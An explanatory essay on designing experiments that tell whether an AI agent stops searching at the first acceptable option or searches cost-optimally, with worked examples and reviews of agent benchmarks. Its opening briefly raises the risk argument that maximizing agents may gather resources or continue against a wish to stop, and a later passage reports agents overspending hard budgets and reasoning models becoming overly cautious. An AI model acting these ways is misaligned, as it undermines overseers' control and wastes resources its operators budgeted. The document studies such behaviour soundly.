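# How to test whether an AI agent stops at the first acceptable option or searches until the cost outweighs the gain

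## Two stopping rules that can look the same

In sequential search, the searcher chooses among options it can examine only one at a time. A person looking for a flat visits flats one after another and signs a lease without seeing every flat in the city. A software agent does much the same when it opens product pages on a shopping site and then places an order. Economists and psychologists have two standard accounts of how such a search ends. In one, the searcher takes the first option that meets a fixed standard for what is good enough. In the other, the searcher keeps looking as long as another look is worth more than it costs.

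The question matters for AI agents because some arguments about AI risk assume that trained agents maximize. An agent that pushes its objective as far as it can may have reasons to gather resources, or to continue when someone wants it to stop, that an agent that accepts "good enough" lacks. Search is a convenient setting in which to try to find out whether a particular agent behaves like a maximizer, because the theory of both rules already exists.

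### Simon's house seller

The "good enough" account goes back to Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Simon objected that economic theory assumed, without evidence, that people put a value on every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently and attach probabilities to them. In one of his examples, a person selling a house receives offers one at a time and may have to answer each before hearing the next. The seller regards $15,000 or more as acceptable and anything less as unsatisfactory, and sells to the first bidder who offers at least that much. Simon called this threshold the aspiration level, a term he borrowed from psychology. He added in a footnote that someone who proceeds this way never has to estimate the cost of further information.

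Simon's term for stopping at the first acceptable option is "satisficing", but the version worth testing is stricter than his. In first-acceptable stopping, the agent takes the first option that meets a standard, and that standard does not depend on the cost of searching or on what else is available. Simon let the standard rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he even allowed that in the long run such changing standards might lead to the same choices as optimal search with costs. If standards adapt that well, the agent's choices cannot show which rule it follows, so the useful comparison is between optimal search and a fixed standard.

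### What one more look is worth

The rival account came a few years later. In his lecture, Simon credits George Stigler's 1961 paper with bringing search back into ordinary economic maximization. In Stigler's example, a person buying a second-hand car searches until the cost of searching equals its marginal return. McMillan and Rothschild (1994) describe the classical form of the problem in their survey, *Search*. The searcher pays a fixed cost for one random draw from a distribution of opportunities, then either keeps it or pays again for another. In McCall (1970), *Economics of Information and Job Search*, the searcher is an unemployed worker and the draws are job offers.

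An inspection is a paid look at an option, and the quality distribution is the distribution that the options' values come from. Cost-optimal search stops when the expected gain from one more inspection no longer exceeds its cost.

This gives a threshold that one can compute. Suppose the best option so far is worth y, and another inspection costs c and reveals a value x. If x turns out below y, the agent keeps what it had and has lost only c. If x is higher, the agent gains x − y. Before looking, then, the expected gain is the average of max(x − y, 0) over the quality distribution. That average shrinks as y grows, since a better option in hand is harder to beat and leaves less room for improvement. At one value of y, the reservation value R, the gain exactly equals the cost:

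c = E[max(x − R, 0)]

With anything below R in hand, the agent should look again. With R or more, it should stop.

The agent needs to weigh only one further look, even when it could take many. *Search and Satisficing*, a set of lecture slides by the economist Mark Dean (2017), shows why by working backwards from the end. With one option left, the comparison above is the whole problem. With two left, if the best option found so far is below R, the agent should inspect another, because it can always look once and then stop. If the best so far is above R, the agent knows it will stop after the next look whatever it finds, so the expected gain from that look alone would have to exceed its cost, and it doesn't. The same reasoning applies to any number of remaining options.

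The argument holds only if the cost stays constant and the agent knows the quality distribution at the start, so that it has nothing to learn about the distribution while searching. McMillan and Rothschild attribute the single unchanging threshold to the fact that a searcher who rejects an option faces the same problem again. Options also have to be alike before inspection, although Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, extended the rule to options that differ in advance.

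Engineers have written a version of this rule into some AI systems. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) asks a language model for answers one at a time, has a second model score each, and stops once the expected gain from another answer no longer justifies its cost. It learns the distribution of scores as it goes, and it cut the average number of samples by up to 80 percent while maintaining answer quality. An outsider can read BEACON's stopping rule in its algorithm. If an agent instead picked up its search habits in training, no line of code states the rule, so the outsider has to infer it from the agent's behaviour.

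### The running example

In a simple example, option values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 100, the agent knows this distribution, the supply of options is unlimited, and each inspection deducts 2 points.

If the agent holds an option worth y, the next one beats it with probability (100 − y)/100, and when it does, the average improvement is (100 − y)/2. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain of (100 − y)²/200.

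| Best value so far | Chance the next option beats it | Average improvement if it does | Expected gain | Cost-optimal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40% | 20 | 8 | inspect |
| 70 | 30% | 15 | 4.5 | inspect |
| 80 | 20% | 10 | 2 | stop (a tie) |
| 90 | 10% | 5 | 0.5 | stop |

Setting (100 − R)²/200 = 2 gives R = 80. One option in five is worth 80 or more, so the number of inspections follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/0.2 = 5. McCall used the same calculation for the expected length of unemployment. An episode is one run of the agent through one search task. A fifth of episodes end at the first inspection, and roughly one in ten goes past the tenth.

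We can check R against the agent's average return. The options it accepts lie between 80 and 100 and average 90. Five inspections cost 10, so the agent nets 80 on average, which equals R. Weitzman points out that with unlimited identical options, the reservation value is the expected return from searching optimally. The agent therefore accepts an option when it is worth at least as much as starting over.

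### Why more episodes do not help

Now consider a second agent in the same task that has no information about costs or distributions. It takes the first option that meets a fixed aspiration level of 80. If the options come up as 34, 71, 78 and 86, both this agent and the cost-optimal agent pass over the first three and take the 86. They also stop at the same option in every other sequence, because both apply the same cutoff to the same values.

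So every possible record of behaviour is equally probable under both rules. Dean derives the optimal strategy and remarks that it "sounds exactly like satisficing". Ten thousand episodes would locate the agent's threshold (the lowest value at which it stops in practice, whichever rule it follows) very precisely, but they would not change the odds of one rule against the other.

The rules differ in how the threshold is set. Simon recognized this in the appendix to his 1955 paper, where he worked out the optimal acceptance price for his house seller. The seller needs nearly complete information about the probability distribution of offers in every later period to compute that price, but can then apply it by comparing each offer with it. An observer who watches episodes under constant conditions sees only the comparisons.

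An agent whose threshold differs from the predicted optimum may still be searching optimally given its own costs and beliefs. A threshold of 70 is optimal if each inspection costs the agent 4.5 points, and the agent might count something beyond the stated price of 2, such as time or computation. A threshold of 89 is optimal for an agent that wrongly believes values run up to 110. McCall's overoptimistic job-seekers make this mistake and stay unemployed too long. Unless the experimenter can measure or control what the agent thinks an inspection costs and what it expects to find, almost any single threshold is consistent with either rule.

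Earnings are also a poor way to tell the two rules apart. In the running example, an agent with a fixed aspiration level of 70 nets about 78.3 points per episode, against 80 for the optimum, so an agent could earn 98 percent of the maximum without ever weighing the cost of further search.

### What final choices hide

All of this assumes that the observer can watch the search. An observer who sees only the agent's final choice can infer less, and Dean explains why in slides that separate two cases.

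Suppose the agent always goes through the options in the same order, A before B before C, and all three are good enough. It takes A whenever A is available, B when A is missing, and C only when both are missing. From its choices alone, the agent looks like a maximizer that prefers A to B and B to C and always picks its favourite.

If the order instead changes between occasions and nobody records it, satisficing can explain any set of choices, so fitting the choices is no evidence that the agent satisfices. Suppose the agent takes A when offered A, B and C, but takes B when offered only A and B. A consistent maximizer with a strict preference would not do that, but a satisficer might if B came up first the second time. Any other set of choices can be explained the same way, by assuming that every option is acceptable and that the agent took whichever it saw first.

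So the observer needs to know which options the agent inspected, and in what order. Dean (2017) notes in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* that satisficing makes two predictions that such a log can test. The agent should take the last option it inspected, unless it has inspected them all. And the better the best option so far, the more likely the search is to end. A shopper who decides beforehand to look at three shops, whatever turns up, violates the second prediction and will often violate the first. Dean found a similar pattern in records of people buying books online, where the price a shopper had already found did not affect whether the shopper went on to another store, though he warns that the data had little statistical power. In the laboratory, by contrast, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) found in *Search and Satisficing* that most people stop at a threshold.

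An AI agent's inspections are usually easy to log, since each page it opens is an action that the software can record. (Dean cautions that human browsers can open a page without taking in what is on it, and the same caution seems to apply here.) With the log, a tester can identify an agent that always looks at three options. But in the running example the log can't distinguish first-acceptable stopping from cost-optimal search, because under both rules the agent takes the last option it inspected and is more likely to stop the better its best find is.

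### Two shopping traces

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) published labelled logs of this kind in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*. Their benchmark, MemoryArena, tests whether AI agents can use what they learned in earlier sessions. In its shopping tasks, the agent buys six products one after another, choosing each from five candidates in shuffled order. Most of the products have to be compatible with earlier purchases.

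In one case study, the fifth purchase in a bundle was a brightening gel cream, preferably at the lowest price, with $99.52 of the budget left. GPT-5-mini searched, opened Option 1 at $19.99 and bought it. A single trace represents both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It begins the same way, but the agent then goes back, works through Options 2 to 4, and opens and buys Option 5. Option 5 was the cheapest, at $13.45 in the trace and $15.50 in the list of candidates. The paper calls GPT-5-mini's behaviour "satisficing" and the other two models' behaviour "optimizing".

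These labels seem fair as descriptions of how far each agent looked, but we learn much less from them about stopping rules. The paper is about memory, so a finer distinction wasn't necessary.

Claude and Gemini, the thorough shoppers, opened all five options and bought the last one they opened, as a first-acceptable stopper does. An agent whose fixed standard was "a brightening cream below a certain price", with the limit between the prices of Option 5 and the next-cheapest option, would have made the same clicks, rejecting four options and buying the fifth. A cost-optimal searcher would also have opened all five if viewing a page took almost no effort. Claude and Gemini may also simply have been following the prompt, which told every agent, "Never pick the first option; compare all candidates".

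That instruction makes GPT-5-mini's trace even harder to interpret. The agent may have bought Option 1 straight away because it had a low aspiration level, or because it failed to follow instructions, which has little to do with any stopping rule. The purchase could even be cost-optimal, because the task capped each purchase at 20 rounds of interaction. The task had no other penalty for looking at more options, and if looking had no downside at all, a cost-optimal searcher would have continued as long as there was any chance of a better deal. Going through all five pages takes only about 11 actions, but an agent might still treat rounds as scarce, and nobody measured whether GPT-5-mini did.

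The goal of finding the lowest price is awkward for this test because an agent cannot know that a cream is the cheapest of five until it has seen all five prices. An agent that stops at the first acceptable option therefore has to set its own price limit. If GPT-5-mini set one, its trace shows only that the limit was at least $19.99.

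## Building the task and writing down the predictions first

GPT-5-mini's purchase was hard to interpret because nobody had fixed how much a cheaper cream was worth to the agent, what it gave up by opening another page, or what it expected to find there. An experimenter who builds the task can set all three in advance. The running example, with values spread evenly between 0 and 100 and 2 points deducted per inspection, needs only a few more decisions before an agent can attempt it.

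### Setting up the task

Each option needs a value that the agent can read without error, such as a number on the page ("quality score: 71"). A product description is riskier, because an agent that passes over a good product may simply have misjudged it. *The Consumer's Reservation Price as an Adaptive Aspiration Level* (van Baal, 2026) reports an experiment with 428 human shoppers that removed nearly everything except the price. Participants bought goods with names like "Product G" from shops whose pages all looked alike. The goods had a known resale value and no other features.

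The next step is to define the payoff in the same unit as the values. In this task, the agent earns the value of the option it takes, minus 2 points for each inspection. If it leaves without taking an option, it only loses the points for its inspections. The instructions should state this too. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied whether language-model agents give up on a search tool that has stopped working. Their basic prompt didn't mention the step limit or that unanswered questions counted as wrong. They acknowledge that this alone could make it reasonable to keep searching, so they also tested prompts that stated both.

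A test based on the formula for the reservation value should subtract a fixed number of points for each check, because the formula assumes a constant cost. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) instead multiplies the final reward by a discount factor for each check. That is a sensible way to account for the cost of information, but it takes more points from an agent that already holds something good. At a factor of 0.95, one check takes 4 points from an agent holding 80 and 2 points from an agent holding 40.

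Each inspection also has to be a separate action in the log. If a results page shows eight scores at once, nobody can tell which of them would have ended the search. The agent should see placeholders ("Option 1", "Option 2") and have one tool that reveals a single value and another that chooses an option. Some agents send several tool calls at once, so the harness (the program that passes the model's actions to the tools and returns the results) should accept only one inspection per turn.

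One design choice is whether the agent can take an option it hasn't opened. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026) distinguishes search problems with obligatory inspection, where the searcher can only take a box it has opened, from problems where it may commit to an unopened box and accept the risk. In the running example, an unopened option is worth 50 on average. The reservation value falls as the cost of an inspection rises, and it reaches 50 at a cost of 12.5 points. Above that cost, an agent that may choose blind does best by taking any option without inspecting it, which an observer could easily mistake for a very low standard. Making inspection obligatory is simpler.

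The agent also needs to know the cost, the quality distribution and the number of options. Even an ideal searcher can change its threshold during the search if it doesn't know the distribution. Van Baal describes a model by the economist Michael Rothschild (1974), in which each observed price may change the searcher's estimate of what other sellers charge. An optimal learner can then look a lot like an agent whose standards drift.

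The task can offer unlimited options, because software can generate a new value whenever the agent asks, but the number of steps has to be finite. A limit of 50 inspections should rarely matter to an agent with a threshold of 80, which would fail to find an acceptable option in that many inspections only about once in 70,000 episodes.

Finally, each episode should start in a new conversation, with no notes, files or stored memories from earlier ones, so that earlier episodes don't affect the agent's search. In *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings* (Fong, Natan and Pantle, 2024), participants first searched lists that mostly put better products nearer the top. When the experimenters switched to a random order without announcing it, participants kept favouring the top of the list for several rounds. Van Baal varied the order of the tasks between participants because experimenters can't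 erase a person's memory, but they can usually delete a language model's context.

### Why the analyst must not choose the beliefs

The instructions have to specify both search costs and beliefs about the options, because either one can explain the same behaviour. People open products at the top of a list more often than products further down, perhaps because they find scrolling tiresome or because they expect the top products to be better. Fong and colleagues point out that even a random order does not separate the two explanations if participants don't know that the order is random. Ignoring beliefs can lead to a large error. When they predicted how much shoppers would lose if a shop pushed poor products to the top, they got 3.3 percent with a model that ignored beliefs and 0.84 percent with one that allowed for learning.

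Sato and Shirakawa (2024), in *Feasible Search Behavior*, work out how much behaviour an analyst with this kind of freedom could call optimal. In their model, each of several boxes holds either a high or a low reward. The agent pays to open a box and receives a signal about the reward, which may be anything from useless to perfectly clear. The agent searches optimally, following Weitzman's rule. The analyst sees how often the agent opens each box but doesn't know how informative the signals are.

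The paper's main theorem describes every pattern of opening probabilities that is optimal under some set of signals. Suppose three boxes each hold 0 or 100 with equal probability, and opening one costs 2. By the theorem's formula, an agent could average anywhere from 1 to about 2.89 boxes per episode and still be searching optimally. The data could therefore show that an agent that always opens all three boxes is not searching optimally, but could show this for few other agents.

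A single set of signals makes all these patterns optimal by leaving the agent indifferent between the possible search orders and, at the right moments, between stopping and going on. Sato and Shirakawa also show that the patterns don't depend on these ties as long as the boxes aren't too different. For any of the most extreme patterns, the signals can then be altered slightly so that every optimal strategy produces almost exactly that pattern.

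Estimates of the inspection cost have the same problem. Suppose the agent always opens the first of these boxes, opens the second in 80 percent of episodes and the third in 64 percent. Any inspection cost from zero to 12.5 points is consistent with these rates. More episodes would not narrow this range, because it remains even when the opening probabilities are known exactly.

The theorem also covers a case closer to this task, in which the agent sees each reward perfectly and the analyst knows the average value of each box but not how the values vary around it. The analyst can call the same set of patterns optimal in this case as in the first. A readable score removes the doubt about signals, and stating the distribution removes the doubt about variation if the agent believes the stated distribution.

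An experimenter can check this by asking the agent what it expects. With only one question, the experimenter should probably ask about the average. In *The Importance of Price Beliefs in Consumer Search*, Jindal and Aribarg (2020) found that measuring differences in the prices shoppers expected mattered much more than measuring differences in how uncertain they were.

The experimenter should likewise set the cost as a number. In *Search Costs and Context Effects*, Karle, Kerzenmacher and colleagues (2024) ran an online search experiment in which every price quote took the same physical effort to obtain. When they raised the scale of the prices, their estimates of the search cost rose too. A cost inferred from behaviour may therefore reflect something other than effort.

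### Rules that come from the prompt or the harness

Even a well-specified task won't reveal an agent's own stopping rule if a developer has written one into its instructions. Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Clearing the Fog*, wanted shopping agents to search more before buying. Their prompt for WebShop, a simulated online shop, gives the agent ten steps. In steps 1 to 6, headed "STRICT EXPLORATION", the agent must not settle for a product that lacks a requested attribute. From step 7, under the heading "ADAPTIVE TOLERANCE", it must buy the best partial match it has recorded.

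The people who wrote the prompt chose both this agent's rule and the step at which it changes. In a log without the prompt, the agent would seem to have a high threshold that drops sharply towards the end. An observer might conclude that it lowers its standards after disappointment, or that it panics as the steps run out.

Training can introduce a rule or a cost less visibly. Guan and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate shopping sessions for training smaller models. For each task, they kept as training data the session with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for every step. Older training data pushed agents towards short searches more strongly. In the recorded human sessions that many WebShop agents learn from, moving to the next page, going back and returning to the home page together made up about 0.1 percent of actions. A model trained only on such sessions never did any of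 these things, so it appeared to accept options readily, but it may just have been copying the recorded sessions.

A harness can impose a stopping rule without changing the prompt. In one of Zhang and colleagues' conditions, once the agent had judged five search results in a row useless, the harness removed every action except answering, which forced the agent to stop. Without this restriction, the same models mostly ignored those judgments. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered after five such results on only 1 of 292 questions. When the prompt stated the five-result rule but the harness didn't enforce it, two of the four open models partly followed the rule and the other two did not.

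Qwen3-8B scored 0.474 with the enforced rule and 0.464 when the prompt stated the step limit and the agent decided for itself, so success rates would not have shown who was applying the rule.

A prompt that tests the model's own stopping rule should therefore describe the task and the payoff and give no advice about when to stop. It should leave out instructions like "compare all candidates", which the agents in the cream example received. A company that wants to know how its finished product behaves can reasonably keep such instructions, but it is then testing the model, prompt and harness together.

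### When the model recognizes the problem

If we state every number, the model may recognize a textbook search problem, with a known distribution, a constant cost and an unlimited supply of options. It may then work out the answer of 80 and apply it. In that case, the experiment would show that the model can do the calculation, but not how it shops.

Ding and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a hundred small problems in which one of three boxes held a prize. The agent could check boxes before committing to one, but each check reduced the reward. When the prompt stated the probabilities and the model could reason before acting, its actions matched the optimal strategy in 94 percent of cases. The match rate was 23 percent without the probabilities, and 20 percent with the probabilities but no reasoning.

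The same model did worse in a less artificial task, where it answered factual questions and could look something up at a cost. Without stated probabilities, it sometimes mentioned the cost in its reasoning but did not consistently connect it to the decision. It tended to answer if it could think of a plausible candidate and to look things up otherwise.

Models don't always find the optimum, even when a problem is well posed. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) describes a simulated coding job with 46 possible states, in which Claude agents received a one-page description and chose a move in each state. Their choices matched the computed optimum in 54 percent of states when they answered quickly and in 59 percent when they reasoned first. The agents' probability estimates seem to have been good enough, because when a conventional solver used such estimates to choose the moves, the job took 29.94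 minutes on average, the same as with the true probabilities. It took more than 32 minutes when the agents chose the moves themselves.

That is some reassurance for complicated tasks, but the running example can be solved with one line of algebra, so it seems safer to disguise it. For instance, the agent could choose among suppliers whose quality scores are "spread evenly from 0 to 100" and lose 2 points for every data sheet it opens. The distribution has to stay in the prompt, or we would again have to guess what the agent believes.

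The experimenter can also run an undisguised version of the task. If the agent searches optimally only when the problem looks like a textbook exercise, it can apply the rule but doesn't do so in ordinary work. To find out whether the agent recognized the disguised problem, the experimenter can ask it in a copy of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues collected judgments this way so that neither the question nor the answer could affect what the agent did next.

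### Planted options

To test which of two rules an agent follows, the experimenter can deliberately include an option whose value lies between the thresholds the rules predict. Most randomly drawn options provide little evidence, because any sensible agent would accept a 97 and reject a 12.

Suppose the experimenter runs the task at two inspection costs, 2 and 8 points. The reservation value is 80 at the lower cost and 60 at the higher one, since (100 − 60)²/200 = 8. In both conditions the first two options are worth 34 and 41, and the third is a planted option worth 70. A cost-optimal agent passes over the 70 when inspections cost 2 and takes it when they cost 8. An agent with a fixed aspiration level takes the 70 in both conditions if its level is 70 or lower, and keeps looking in both if its level is higher. If earlier episodes have shown that the agent's threshold is near 80 at the lower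 cost, its decision about the 70 at the higher cost is enough to show which rule it follows.

With purely random values, only one option in five would fall between 60 and 80. (One decision is enough only for an agent that always acts the same way. Language models often don't, so the experimenter still needs repeated episodes.)

The two possible mistakes lose the agent different numbers of points. At a search cost of 2, continuing to search is worth 80 points on average, so an agent that settles for 70 gives up 10. At a search cost of 8, one more look gains 4.5 points on average, so an agent that looks once more and then stops loses 3.5. An agent that cares more about large losses than small ones may get the first decision right and be careless about the second. The experimenter can increase the loss from the second mistake by moving the planted option closer to 80. At 75, the unnecessary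 look gains only about 3.1 points on average, and the agent loses about 5 points from either mistake.

Planting can also make the instructions false, for example if they say that values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 but the third option is always 70. One solution is to generate many random sequences and keep those whose third value falls between 68 and 72, about 4 percent of them. Every sequence the agent sees could then have come up by chance. The set as a whole is still biased, but an agent with no memory of earlier episodes can't notice that.

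### Three other rules

Some agents follow neither of the two main rules, and the most awkward rival is an aspiration level that adapts. The idea comes from psychology in the 1940s, and the economist Reinhard Selten (1996), in *Aspiration Adaptation Theory*, presented in English a general model that Heinz Sauermann and he had published in 1962. Van Baal's version concerns a shopper with a price limit A, the most the shopper will currently pay. After each new price, the limit moves towards B, the lowest price found so far:

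new A = b₀ + b₁ × (old A) + b₂ × (B − old A)

The constant b₀ is negative, because people tend to become more demanding as they search. The weight b₁ measures how much of the old limit carries over and is at most 1. The weight b₂ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the limit is falling than when it is rising.

Van Baal's example is a woman who wants to pay 600 euros for a refrigerator. She sees one for 800 and raises her limit to 700. The next price is 1,000, but 800 is still the lowest she knows, so she raises her limit again, to 750. These two steps fit the equation with b₀ = 0, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 1/2. She eventually pays 720. In the experiment, participants stated their limit before the first shop and after each shop where they didn't buy, and van Baal reports that the model explained the changes well.

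When higher values are better, the directions reverse, and an agent's aspiration level sinks towards the best value it has seen. If the level starts at 80 and closes half the gap after each option, it falls to 57 after the 34 and to 49 after the 41. The agent then takes the planted 70 at either cost. In those episodes it behaves the same as an agent with a fixed level of 60. To tell the two apart, the experimenter can also plant the 70 in first place. The fixed agent still takes it, but the adapting agent's level has dropped only to 75, so it keeps looking.

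Adapting and fixed aspiration levels differ most when no option can meet the level. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, simulated a learner that repeatedly chooses among eight options with unknown chances of paying off. When no option could be expected to beat its aspiration level, the learner never stopped exploring, and its losses kept growing. A version that lowered the level in response to the evidence lost less. In a search task, an agent with a fixed level above 100 would keep searching until it ran out of steps.

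A second rival rule is to decide in advance how many options to inspect. The shoppers in Stigler's 1961 paper search this way, as van Baal notes. The rule ignores the values found during the search, but it can still take the cost into account. In the running example, the best of n options is worth 100n/(n + 1) on average, so the nth option adds 100/(n(n + 1)) points. The sixth adds about 2.4 and the seventh about 1.8, so the agent should plan to inspect six options at a cost of 2. At a cost of 8, it should plan to inspect three. Both this agent and a cost-optimal searcher search less when the cost rises, so a shorter search is not enough to show cost-optimal stopping. To tell them apart, look at searches where the cost is 2 and the first option is worth 97. The agent with a fixed plan still opens five more, while a cost-optimal searcher stops.

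The third is deadline stopping, in which the agent keeps searching until its budget of steps is nearly used up and then takes whatever it has found. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the number of steps some of their agents could take, those agents shifted their answers to the new deadline.

An agent may also mix these rules. In Van Baal's account, shoppers buy only once they have found an acceptable price and seen as many prices as they think they need. An agent like this may ignore an excellent first offer and then, from the third offer on, stop at the first acceptable one.

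### The predictions

The table shows which way each manipulation should move each kind of agent. It assumes that the agent knows the cost and the quality distribution, that options don't run out, and that the step limit is too far away to matter except to an agent that uses the deadline to decide when to stop.

| Manipulation | Fixed aspiration | Adapting aspiration | Cost-optimal search | Fixed sample size | Deadline stopping |
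|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the cost per inspection | Threshold stays | Threshold stays, unless the cost influenced the starting level | Threshold falls | Same number of inspections, or fewer if the agent planned for the cost | Stops at the same step |
| Raise all values by the same amount | Threshold stays, so searches get shorter | Threshold rises partway as better options appear | Threshold rises by the full amount from the start | Same number of inspections | Stops at the same step |
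| Randomize the order and say so | Same threshold after good and poor starts | Lower threshold after a poor start | Same threshold after good and poor starts | Same number in every order | Same step in every order |
| Allow a return to earlier options | Never goes back | Sometimes goes back after its level has dropped | Never goes back | Usually goes back | Goes back to its best find at the deadline |
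| Announce a threshold, or ask for one | Adopts the announced value; names the same value at every cost | Starts at the announced value, then drifts | Ignores the announced value if payoffs are unchanged; names a lower value at a higher cost | Names a number of options | Names a number of steps |

No single manipulation separates all five rules. Randomizing the order of options and letting the agent return to earlier ones help exclude the other three rules, but don't distinguish a fixed aspiration level from cost-optimal search. Changing the cost distinguishes those two, but it can also shorten the search of an agent that plans its sample size. None of the five manipulations changes when a deadline stopper stops, so the experimenter should also vary the step limit.

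The analysis is worth testing before any agent is tested. Each of the five rules fits in a few lines of code, and the experimenter can run these programs through the task to check that the planned measurements differ between them. Zhang and colleagues did something similar and found a flaw in their first measure, which compared how often agents stopped after four or five failed searches with how often they stopped after one or two. A simulated agent whose stopping depended only on how far into the episode it was scored 0.5 on this measure, because long runs of failures come late in an episode. Their better measure compares different histories at the same step.

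They had also written down their predictions, and one was wrong. They expected the first measure to stay near zero for Qwen3-32B, a larger model that was given its step limit, but it was 0.32. The same-step measure was 0.00, which suggests that the model was mostly responding to time. Because they had defined the same-step measure after seeing earlier results, they registered it as the main measure of a new experiment with 300 fresh questions. All nineteen of their tests in that experiment came out as predicted.

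The same flaw could easily occur in a search task. The best option found so far never gets worse as an episode goes on, so an agent that stops based only on how long it has searched will seem to stop more often when it has found a good option. The experimenter should compare episodes at the same inspection, for example by checking whether agents on their third option stop more often when their best so far is 85 than when it is 65.

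## Varying the cost of each step

Changing the cost of an inspection is the most direct way to tell the two rules apart, because a reservation value depends on the cost and a fixed aspiration level doesn't.

For the running example, the reservation value solves (100 − R)²/200 = c, which gives

R = 100 − √(200c)

An option reaches this threshold with probability (100 − R)/100, so a cost-optimal agent inspects 100/√(200c) options on average. The table compares that agent with one whose aspiration level is always 80.

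| Cost per inspection | Cost-optimal threshold | Average inspections | Average net score | Fixed threshold | Average inspections | Average net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 80 | 5 | 87.5 |
| 2 | 80 | 5 | 80 | 80 | 5 | 80 |
| 8 | 60 | 2.5 | 60 | 80 | 5 | 50 |

Each cost is four times the one before, and each increase halves the cost-optimal agent's average number of inspections.

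The experimenter can use the same sequences of values at all three costs. Suppose the options come up as 34, 62, 85 and 93. A cost-optimal agent takes the 62 when each inspection costs 8 points, the 85 when it costs 2 and the 93 when it costs 0.5. The agent with the fixed level takes the 85 at all three costs.

Average search length is a weaker test, partly because an agent that plans its sample size also searches less when the cost rises. It is also noisy. At the lowest cost, a cost-optimal agent's number of inspections per episode has a standard deviation of about 9.5.

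The high-cost condition is probably more informative than the low-cost one. At a cost of 0.5, the agent with the fixed level loses only 2.5 points per episode by not becoming pickier. At a cost of 8, it loses 10 points, which is harder to dismiss as too small to matter.

### Making the cost count

Laboratory experiments usually deduct the cost of each inspection from a person's earnings. A language model has no earnings, so a stated cost affects its choices only if the instructions tell it to maximize its net score or if training has taught it to take such costs into account.

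The simplest method is to deduct points for each inspection, as the running example does. Multiplying the reward by a discount factor d for each inspection also works, but the threshold R then solves a different equation, R = d × E[max(x, R)]. In the running example, factors of about 0.994, 0.976 and 0.882 produce the thresholds of 90, 80 and 60. When the factor is close to 1, small changes in it move the threshold a lot.

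A price of $2 per search determines a stopping threshold only if the instructions also say what a good result is worth and whether the agent benefits from unspent money.

The agent's operator pays for tokens, the units of text that a model processes, but they are an awkward cost to use in an experiment because the cost of a step is not constant. *CARE-PO* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to make fewer tool calls, explains that the result of each call stays in the model's context, and the model processes it again on every later turn. Later inspections therefore tend to cost more. If the cost rises from 2 points at the first inspection to 4.5 at the sixth, the cost-optimal threshold falls from 80 to 70 during the episode. An observer who assumed a constant cost could think the agent was lowering its aspiration level in response to disappointing results.

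The experimenter can't remove the token cost, but can keep it small by making each page short.

### A price per step and a budget cap

Much of the research on whether agents consider costs limits the number of calls instead of charging for each one, and the two treatments lead to different predictions.

Suppose the agent can inspect at most ten options and can return to the best one. If inspections are free, a cost-optimal agent inspects all ten unless it finds a 100. If each inspection costs 2 points, the agent stops when it finds an option worth 80 or more, whether the cap is 10 or 100. Raising the cap from 10 to 100 affects only about one episode in nine, when the first ten options are all worth less than 80. The average number of inspections rises from about 4.5 to 5.

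*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested web-search agents with capped search budgets. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web-research questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 7.9 searches per question with a budget of 10, 13.8 with a budget of 30, and 14.2 with a budget of 100.

The agent may not have adjusted its searching to the budget, because an agent that ignored the budget would have produced similar numbers. If such an agent had a constant 7 percent chance of stopping after each search, it would make about 14.2 searches on average without a cap. A cap of 10 or 30 would reduce that average to about 7.4 or 12.6.

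The agent left most of its budget of 100 searches unused, although only 12.6 percent of its answers were correct. Liu, Wang and colleagues explain that it stopped because it concluded that it had a sufficient answer or was stuck. The first reason sounds like stopping at the first acceptable option. It could also be cost-optimal if the agent treated the time or tokens for another search as a cost. The experiment didn't set a cost per search, which would have helped us distinguish the two explanations.

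They then added a display that showed the agent, after each tool result, how much budget it had used and how much remained. At a budget of 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro's searches rose from 7.9 to 8.5, and its accuracy rose from 10.3 to 12.8 percent. At a budget of 100, accuracy also rose for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. But the display also included advice on using tools at different budget levels and an instruction to "Make the best use of the available resources", so we can't credit the change to the budget information alone.

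When many tasks share a cap on searches, each search used on one task leaves one fewer for the rest. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested agents under a shared budget in *To Call or Not to Call*. The agents described 500 entities from real chat logs and decided for each whether to search the web first. The prompt gave a total budget of $10,000 and a price per search, which ranged from $0 to $10,000 across conditions.

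At $20 or less per search, the budget is enough to search on every question. The prompt assigned no value to unspent money, so a higher price within that range gave the agent no reason to search less. At $50, the budget covers only 200 searches, and the agent should save them for the questions where they help most. Each search then has an opportunity cost, but its size depends on what the agent expects from the remaining questions, so nobody can calculate a threshold without knowing those expectations.

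Most of the six open models searched less at higher prices, but they consistently overspent even when the prompt stated how many searches remained. Qwen3-30B-A3B came closest to staying within the limit, followed by GPT-OSS-120B, while Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 3.1 24B responded little to the price. When the agents had to work out the remaining number themselves, none of them controlled their spending.

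The prompt also told the agents to use tools only when external information was necessary, and not when the answer was known. Neither instruction depends on cost, so an agent that followed them literally would have ignored cost, regardless of how it would have behaved without them.

When an experiment sets a hard budget, prices can matter only because they determine whether the agent exceeds it. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave tools different prices and each task a hard budget. An answer earned its full reward if the agent stayed within budget and nothing if it didn't, so spending even less brought no benefit. Strong models often overspent by retrying calls, even with feedback on the budget after every call. More advanced reasoning models complied better but became too cautious. An agent with either stopping rule could fail to plan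 under a limit in these ways.

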